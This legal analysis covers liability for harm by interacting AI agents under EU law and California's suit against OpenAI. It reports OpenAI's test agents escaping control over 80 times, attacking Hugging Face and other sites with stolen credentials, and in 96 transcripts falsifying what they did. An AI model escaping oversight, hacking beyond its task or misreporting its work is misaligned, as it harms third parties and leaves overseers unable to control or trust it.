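Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists shorter limits of ten days where the incident may have caused a death and two days for widespread infringements.

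To meet these deadlines, the provider can submit an incomplete first report, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, but it must then investigate. The deadlines would be unrealistic if it had to prove the cause first. The Iberian blackout investigators needed almost eleven months, and the US regulators needed almost five after the flash crash. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should help with counterfactual replay, which needs the version that failed.

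Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) defines the causal link by a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, had the system worked properly. Indirect effects count too. In the invented market where three programs each sell 40 contracts and the price breaks at 80, none of the three providers would have to report under a strict but-for test, because any two programs would have sold enough to break the price. The words "in its concrete form" may prevent this, because without one of the sellers the price would probably have broken a little later or fallen a little less. On that reading, almost anyone who contributed would count as a cause. That matters little for a reporting duty, where an unnecessary report creates only some paperwork, but it would be a poor rule for deciding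 who pays for the harm.

The reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), but it probably has little effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them do not apply until December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents.

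### Compensation without proof of fault

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

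An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it, including products connected to it.

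Foreseeability therefore matters much less than in a negligence case, but it still matters. In most countries a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers may well use this defence when an agent behaves in a way that no test had revealed.

Under the Directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also order the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that they may have to compile or classify material for this purpose. That would be valuable after an incident like the July attack,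 where a claimant could learn almost nothing from millions of tokens of unorganized transcripts.

Courts must also presume certain facts, though the defendant can rebut every presumption.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage |
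| A causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what the claimant alleges is likely |

The last presumption matters most for AI. According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, courts will weigh the complexity of the product, the technology, the data and the causal chain. Claimants must argue, but not prove, that they face excessive difficulties. They must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, though the Directive does not define "likely" as a percentage.

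### Which countries are ready

All 27 member states must put the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products first marketed on or after that date. The original text covered only products marketed after December 9, but a correction added the day itself. Older products stay under the old rules.

By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law takes effect on December 9 and covers apps and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will be slightly late, since the bill that a parliamentary committee backed on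 November 19 would apply from January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

A directive takes effect between private parties only through national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will have to interpret the old law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows, and an injured person may get less than the Directive provides.

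The national laws will also differ. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so claimants there might need to show only that proof is difficult. Finland also excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Directive allows countries to exclude that defence but does not expressly allow them to lower the threshold for the presumption, so the Finnish and Swedish wording may reach the EU's Court of Justice.

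### Three agents and a lost photo archive

Suppose Ana, who lives in Croatia, keeps her family photographs with an online storage company and lets a shopping agent manage her subscriptions. The storage company and her payment firm use agents too. All three agents came on the market in January 2027.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The shopping agent finds a new storage plan for €60 a year instead of €96, cancels the old plan and orders the new one |
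| Monday, 9:01 | The payment firm's agent notices an order right after a cancellation and holds the payment for 72 hours to check for fraud |
| Wednesday, 9:01 | The storage company's agent finds that the account has had no paid plan for 48 hours and deletes the photographs |
| Thursday, 9:01 | The payment firm's agent finds no fraud and releases the payment |

Each log shows an agent following its instructions. Ana pays €1,800 to have the photographs recovered from a damaged hard drive. The cheap offer has expired, so she also pays €36 more for storage.

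**Who can be sued.** Ana can sue the developer of her shopping agent. The storage company and the payment firm seem to count as manufacturers if they developed their agents themselves, because the Directive includes companies that make a product for their own use. If they bought the agents from software companies, she would normally have to sue those companies instead, because the Directive does not make a firm liable merely for using a defective agent. If a developer is outside the EU, she can sue the agent's importer or the developer's authorised representative. If a defect in a language model made one of the agents defective, she could also sue the model's developer.

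Ana's emails and bank messages should be enough to make her claim plausible. Each defendant would then have to disclose its evidence about the episode, probably including its logs, the rule its agent applied and any tests of that rule. But the Directive only lets her get evidence from companies she is suing. If she sues only the shopping agent's developer, she can't get the payment firm's log unless national law provides another way. She therefore has a reason to sue all three, although she may have to pay the legal costs of any defendant she loses to.

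The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include shopping and storage agents, and its entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes fraud detection, so Article 12 would not have required any of the companies to log anything. The Directive requires a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so a company that kept no log could not be punished for withholding it. However, a court might then be more willing to accept that Ana faced excessive difficulties.

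The presumptions help Ana little in this case. All the defendants disclosed their evidence, no agent broke a safety rule, and none obviously malfunctioned. The presumption for excessive difficulties is meant for facts that a claimant cannot get at, but Ana can work out exactly what happened from the three logs together. All three agents' actions pass the but-for test. The photographs would have survived if the shopping agent had waited for the payment to clear before cancelling, if the payment firm's agent had not held the payment, or if the storage company's agent had waited two more days.

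The dispute would instead be about whether any of the agents was defective, where the rule about connected products helps Ana more than the presumptions do. Payments are often late, so a shopping agent that cancels a storage plan before the new one is paid for is arguably unsafe, as is a storage agent that permanently deletes files after 48 hours without requesting confirmation. The case against the payment firm looks weakest, because fraud checks protect customers and nothing available to its agent indicated that the photographs depended on this payment.

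If the court finds both the shopping agent and the storage agent defective, Ana can collect the full €1,800 from either developer. The developer who pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. If only the shopping agent is defective, its developer still owes her the full amount, because under the Directive a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's action also helped cause the damage.

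Under these rules, Ana does not have to work out how to divide the damage among the companies. Since each of the three actions was necessary, the Shapley value would assign €600 to each company. The Directive neither requires nor rules out this split, and leaves the companies to settle the matter themselves. That seems sensible, because they have the records and the experts, and Ana gets her money while they work it out.

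If the court finds each agent reasonably safe, Ana gets nothing under the Directive, because the combination of the three agents caused her loss and nobody manufactured that combination. Joint liability applies only to companies that are each already liable, so it cannot create liability for a loss that only the combination caused.

A different problem arises if the records do not show which agent deleted the photographs. If all three had access to the account and nothing distinguishes them, each is about one third likely to have been responsible. Proof is difficult, but a court may well decide that no particular company's product is "likely" to have caused the damage.

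The Directive also excludes many kinds of loss.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| €1,800 to recover private photographs | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness caused by the loss | Yes |
| €36 more for a new plan | No, a purely financial loss |
| Photographs that Ana also used for work | No |
| Photographs leaked but not destroyed | No |
| The storage company's own losses | No, only people can claim, not companies |

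The exclusion of purely financial losses is probably the most important one for agents that shop and pay. If the three agents had bought Ana ten storage plans instead of deleting her photographs, she could not use the Directive to recover the money, however defective the agents were. She would have to rely on contract law, payment law or an ordinary negligence claim, without the Directive's presumptions. According to the Swedish parliament's summary, the new law will cover purely financial loss only where it results from lost or corrupted data.

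### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims. According to EUbusiness, it would have covered any victim, including companies, and any type of damage that national law recognises. A claimant could also have sued a firm that merely used an AI system.

Its main device was a presumption of causality. Suppose the payment firm had ignored a legal duty to review its agent's fraud checks, and the agent then wrongly blocked a payment. Ana would have had to prove the neglect, show that it had probably influenced the agent, and prove that the blocked payment caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the neglect led the agent to block the payment. Only this link would not have needed proof from her, and it is the hardest to prove because it depends on the inner workings of the AI system.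 For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found this link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal would also have let people ask a court for disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, even before suing (Council of the EU, 2024). This would have helped claimants who did not yet know which of several companies to sue.

The proposal would not have been enough for Ana's original claim to succeed. It would have helped her connect a known fault to a harm, but she would first have had to show that somebody was at fault, and each log shows an agent working as intended. The proposal might have done more for a European company in Hugging Face's position, which cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. Such a company could have pointed to the warnings that OpenAI received before the July attack and, if a court agreed that ignoring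 them was a fault, relied on the presumption of causation.

Governments never agreed on the text. The same Council paper records complaints that the presumption was complex and used unclear concepts, which could make it hard to apply. Belgium objected, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2024), that the AI Act's risk categories were a poor basis for rules meant to help victims in court. The criticism is fair, since none of the agents in Ana's case would be high-risk. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. Its formal reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

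In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and lets authorities fine them, and it includes no right to compensation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. This would go further than the Product Liability Directive, which applies only once somebody has marketed a product or put it into service. That limit matters for the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

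## American law: California's suit against OpenAI and harms with several possible authors

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. American law has no general counterpart to Europe's new presumptions, so the state relied on two older and broader laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a danger or harm to the community at large, and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholder names that let the state add people or companies it has not yet identified.

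### What California alleges

The state says OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. It alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it builds into its public models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The claim that OpenAI misled people is based on its assurances to the public that it ran such tests under strict control. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also says OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

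California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", whereas OpenAI had blamed an unexpected combination of events. The earlier warnings made another escape foreseeable, though perhaps not an attack on this scale. As in Sarao's case, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Courts usually focus on the kind of harm, not its size, which favors the state.

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which makes it hard to call such failures rare. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists some of the other targets, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. However, only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before the attack are evidence that it should have seen the attack coming.

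The state also blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. This may be true, but nobody can rerun the events of July with a different company culture, so the claim is much harder to test than one about a specific decision, such as reconnecting the agents to the shared package service.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to end the danger, change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total would depend on how the court counted. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack. The penalties wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

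OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the Attorney General. The claim that every major lab had identified the problem could hurt OpenAI, because it implies that the problem was foreseeable. It could also help by suggesting that OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, which American courts treat as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried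 them.

The two sides also disagree about the records. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had given METR about 1,300 transcripts, so it has more records than that. This doesn't establish that OpenAI had to hand them over to California, but a court, unlike METR, can compel disclosure.

### Why the state does not have to name an agent

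At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Blaming the company also makes the case easier to build. The but-for test fails for the individual agents, because no single one seems to have been necessary for the attack, but it works for OpenAI, which ran all of them and chose to restart the tests.

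The claim about misleading statements requires even less proof. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone lost money to enforce the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could win this claim by showing that OpenAI's public assurances did not match its internal practice, without explaining why the agents attacked.

Public nuisance requires a causal link, but California's courts have accepted a fairly loose one. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, although the government had not shown whose paint was in which house. Other states have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought nuisance law was ill-suited to regulating products. OpenAI will probably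 point out that testing AI agents is very different from the blocked roads and foul smells that nuisance law developed to address.

### If several companies had run the agents

If seven companies had each run 100 of the 700 agents, California could still sue each company over its own testing and public statements. Four non-profits have brought a suit of this sort against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they seek orders governing the companies' future behavior, so the court would not have to divide any damages. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

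Hugging Face would have a much harder time getting compensation. Each company could argue that the other 600 agents would have broken in anyway. People who knowingly take part in a common plan are each liable for all the harm it causes. The agents worked together on the message board, but the companies had no such plan, and because an AI agent is not a legal person, it isn't clear that its agreement counts as its operator's.

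Another difficulty arises when one company's agent finds and posts stolen credentials and another company's agent uses them to break in. If a person had used them, a court might decide that this deliberate crime broke the causal link between the posting and the break-in. Similarly, a person who spills petrol can escape liability if someone else maliciously sets it alight with a cigarette. It is unsettled whether an AI agent's decision should also break the causal link or should count as a malfunction, which normally would not excuse the first company.

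Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on the rules that courts have developed for people who act separately and cause one harm.

### Fires that merge

In August 1918, a locomotive started a fire in a Minnesota bog. It smouldered until October 12, when high winds drove several fires across the region, destroying property that belonged to a man named Anderson. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the railway argued that other fires, which it had not started, might have done the damage. The trial judge told the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the loss, and the jury did. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It declined to adopt a rule that would excuse a railway whenever its fire joined another of innocent or unknown origin and either fire alone would have caused the loss.

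This became known as the substantial-factor test. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. Juries there normally must also apply the but-for test, except where separate causes were each enough to cause the harm.

Suppose a food warehouse controls its freezers through an online service that crashes if it receives 80,000 requests in a minute. Shopping agents run by companies A, B and C each send 40,000 in the same minute. The service crashes, and $600,000 worth of food spoils. This is the same problem as in the invented market with three sellers, except that somebody can now sue. It is slightly harder than Anderson's case because no company's agents sent enough requests to cause the crash alone.

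The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential summaries of the law, covers this in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the weight of any two is enough to push it over. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes, so A, B and C would be causes too. Courts often follow the *Restatement*, though they don't have to.

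The warehouse would still have to show that the companies were careless. If 40,000 requests a minute was a reasonable number to send, and no company could have known what the others were sending, the warehouse gets nothing. The substantial-factor test therefore helps with overdetermination but not with diffuse causation.

The test also works less well as the number of participants grows. If 700 companies had sent the same 120,000 requests, each would have sent about 171. A jury might well call that trivial, and the *Restatement* excuses trivial contributions. All 700 could then escape liability for the same crash that three companies would have had to pay for.

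Timing also matters. If C's requests arrived after the service had crashed, they resemble a fire that reached Anderson's land after everything had burned. The warehouse's log would usually show the order of events, because all the requests arrive at one place. Establishing that order would be much harder if the three agents had acted on different companies' systems.

Finally, courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when residents left the neighborhood because of a gas leak. The warehouse can claim for spoiled food, but if it had only lost a day of sales in the crash, it might have no claim, however careless the companies were. Much of the harm that shopping and trading agents could do is purely financial.

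### Who pays when several are liable

If all three companies are liable for the spoiled food, the usual California rule is joint and several liability, which lets the warehouse collect the full $600,000 from any of them. If it collects from A and the court considers the three equally at fault, A can claim $200,000 each from B and C. If B is bankrupt, A and C share the loss. Many other states make each defendant pay only its own share, at least in some cases. Under that rule, the warehouse would lose $200,000 if B were bankrupt.

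California has limited the rule since 1986. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses, such as spoiled food or medical bills, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

As in Ana's case, joint liability leaves the companies to divide the damages among themselves. But a large AI company with a small part in an accident could end up paying for several small firms with no money. That would give it a reason to keep its agents from dealing with theirs, which might be good for safety but could also shut careful small firms out of the market.

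### Two careless hunters

The merging fires all contributed to the damage, but in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), only one of two shooters had injured the plaintiff's eye. Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson, who both fired shotguns at a bird that flew between them and Summers. He was standing in plain view about 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip, and nobody could tell whose gun had injured his eye.

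Each hunter was about 50% likely to have fired that pellet, just short of the usual standard of "more likely than not". California's Supreme Court held each liable for the whole injury unless he could prove he had not caused it. It reasoned that both had wronged Summers, and that it would be unfair for him to get nothing because he could not say which one had hit him. The court also thought defendants are usually better placed to explain what happened.

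Suppose agents from three companies work on a client's database through one shared login, and one agent deletes the customer records. In the EU, the client's claim might fail because no company is more than about one-third likely to be responsible. The client seems to have a better chance under *Summers*, which could require each company to prove that its agent did not delete the records.

But both hunters had fired at Summers, whereas two of these companies' agents may have done nothing wrong. Having access to a database is more like carrying a gun than firing one. The client might argue that sharing a login was itself careless. It probably was, but unlike the hunters' carelessness, it made the deletion hard to trace without necessarily making it more likely, so a court would have to extend *Summers* to cover it.

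The rule in *Summers* also rests on the assumption that everyone who could have caused the harm is in court. If an outsider might have stolen the login, the culprit may not be among the defendants. This is a realistic worry given how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

If a court did apply the rule, it would probably work better for AI companies than it did for the hunters, who knew no more than Summers about whose pellet had hit him. A company can keep a log that shows its agent did not cause the harm, and the risk of having to prove this in court gives it a good reason to keep one.

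### Market shares

Judith Sindell developed a bladder tumor that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, all using the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't find out who had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court refused to extend *Summers*, because any one defendant was unlikely to have made the pills and the company that did might not be in court.

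It created a new rule instead. If Sindell sued companies that had together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. In 1988 the court added that no company had to cover the shares of companies that were not in court. If the damages were $600,000 and the companies in court had 50%, 30% and 10% of the market, they would pay $300,000, $180,000 and $60,000. Sindell would bear the remaining $60,000.

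The rule is rough in any single case but makes sense over many cases. Because the pills were all equally dangerous, a company that sold 30% of them caused about 30% of the injuries, so if every victim sues, it pays for roughly the harm it did. But agents from different companies have different models, instructions, tools and permissions, so a company with 30% of the market could easily be responsible for 5% or 80% of the accidents.

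Agents that are truly alike usually run on the same model, so a victim who blames the model can sue its developer without knowing which copy was involved. Market-share liability is therefore seldom both workable and necessary. The main exception might be a model with downloadable weights that dozens of firms run in much the same way, where the fault lies in how they run it. A court would still have to choose a measure of market share. Counting customers, agents or requests could give very different shares, and after a one-off accident there would be no later cases to even out the errors.

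### New rules for unintended harm

Members of Congress have begun to propose changes, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would lower the legal barriers for third parties suing AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced AI models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

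The table applies several possible rules to the spoiled food, the deleted records and the European example, in which Ana lost her photographs even though all three agents had followed their instructions.

| Rule | Spoiled food | Deleted records, culprit unknown | Ana's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as now | Careless companies pay | Recovery only if *Summers* applies | No recovery if everyone was careful |
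| Strict liability | All three pay | No recovery until the client identifies the agent | Recovery likely |
| Liability for unintended acts | Depends on what counts as unintended | Recovery if one developer made all three models | Probably no recovery |
| Common fund | The fund pays | The fund pays | The fund pays |
| Presumption against missing logs | Little difference | Companies without logs must clear themselves | No difference |

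Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its agents cause, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. A victim would still have to prove the harm and show that the defendant's agent caused it.

Strict liability gives companies a reason to consider how many agents they run as well as how carefully they run them. Suppose one more agent earns a company $3 a day but causes an average of $5 a day in harm to others, even with every reasonable precaution. The company would run the agent under a negligence rule, because it would pay for none of that harm, but not under strict liability, because it would lose an average of $2 a day.

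Lawmakers would also have to choose whom to hold liable. A developer can change a model's training and see failures across many customers, while the deployer decides what the agent may access. Making only one of them liable weakens the other's incentive to be careful, unless their contract shifts some of the cost. Deployers may also be ordinary people like Ana, who deployed the shopping agent herself. Few people would want her to owe money to a stranger because the agent behaved oddly.

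The best argument against strict liability here is that interacting agents produce too many causes. The payment firm's fraud check was a but-for cause of Ana's loss, and strict liability could make the firm pay for a precaution that protects its customers. A court could avoid this by ruling that some causes are too normal to count, but it would then be judging the companies' conduct, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

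The SAFE AI Act's approach to unintended acts fits the July attack well. KQED wrote that OpenAI's models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's models caused its losses and that nobody had intended the attack. The transcripts and OpenAI's own statements should make this easy. Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI had been careless. Developers would have a strong reason to find out what their models do when a task is impossible or their instructions don't cover the situation.

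Proving what somebody intended will often be harder. If a user tells an agent to "clean up" a storage account and the agent deletes the only backups, the developer can say it did what the user asked. A broad instruction makes almost any act look intended, so developers might encourage users to give their agents very broad permission.

A more serious objection is that the idea focuses on single acts. Each agent in Ana's case did what its operator intended, and only the combination was unintended. Lawmakers could extend the rule to unintended outcomes, but nearly all accidents are unintended, so this would be close to strict liability.

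Compulsory insurance ensures that somebody can pay, but it doesn't make anyone liable, so a victim would still have to prove everything the underlying law requires. Insurers could charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover agents without proper logs and separate identities. To set those prices, they would need good data on past accidents, and there is little for AI agents.

A common fund could pay anyone who proved that an AI agent had caused their loss, regardless of whose agent it was. The United States has a similar trust fund for oil spills, supported by a tax on oil, which can pay for cleaning up a spill even if nobody knows which ship it came from. A fund for AI agents would solve the problem of the deleted records, but under a flat tax, careful companies would pay the same rate as careless ones. The fund could reduce that problem by recovering money from the companies it identified,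 or by raising their contributions after an accident.

US nuclear law offers a compromise. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared pool, up to a limit. Each operator therefore has some reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar pool for AI companies might encourage them to share warnings about dangerous interactions between their systems, which no company can fully see by itself.

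The obvious weakness of insurance is that it may not be able to cover the largest losses. The non-profits' complaint cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. This is a good reason to doubt that insurance could deal with the worst cases, but not much of a reason to leave a warehouse uninsured against $600,000 of spoiled food. The law would have to set a limit on coverage and say who pays for losses above it, which could easily be the victims or the public.

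American courts can punish people for destroying evidence, but the rules do little about a company that never kept a log. People usually have no duty to preserve evidence until they can expect a lawsuit. A federal judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to keep them from the other side.

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the July attack. Their letter could protect only records that still existed in August. OpenAI happened to have kept detailed transcripts, but another company might have had nothing to preserve.

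Under a new rule, courts could presume that an agent caused the harm if its operator had kept no adequate log. The client whose records were deleted would still have to prove its loss, and show that the company's agent had access at the time and that the log fell short of some standard. Depending on the law, it might also have to prove carelessness. The operator could rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as the client's own records.

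This would remove the advantage a company gets from keeping poor records. At present, a log could show either that the company's agent caused the harm or that it didn't, so a company that expects trouble may prefer not to keep one. Under the presumption, having no log would be about as bad for the company as having one that proves its agent caused the harm.

The presumption matters mainly when at least two of the three companies have no log. If two have reliable logs that clear their agents, and nobody else had access, the client already knows that the third company's agent deleted the records. If two have no log, the presumption would make both liable, although one of their agents had done nothing. In *Summers* the innocent hunter had at least fired towards the victim, but here the innocent company's only fault may be bad record-keeping. A fine would fit that fault better than liability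 for the entire loss, especially for a small company. Lawmakers could soften the rule by limiting it to high-stakes uses or by making each company without a log pay only a share of the loss.

They would also have to define an adequate log. If any log were enough, a company could meet the standard with transcripts like the 96 in which OpenAI's agents falsified what they had done. If the records had to come from a source that neither the agent nor its operator controlled, few companies could comply today, and the presumption would apply to the rest.
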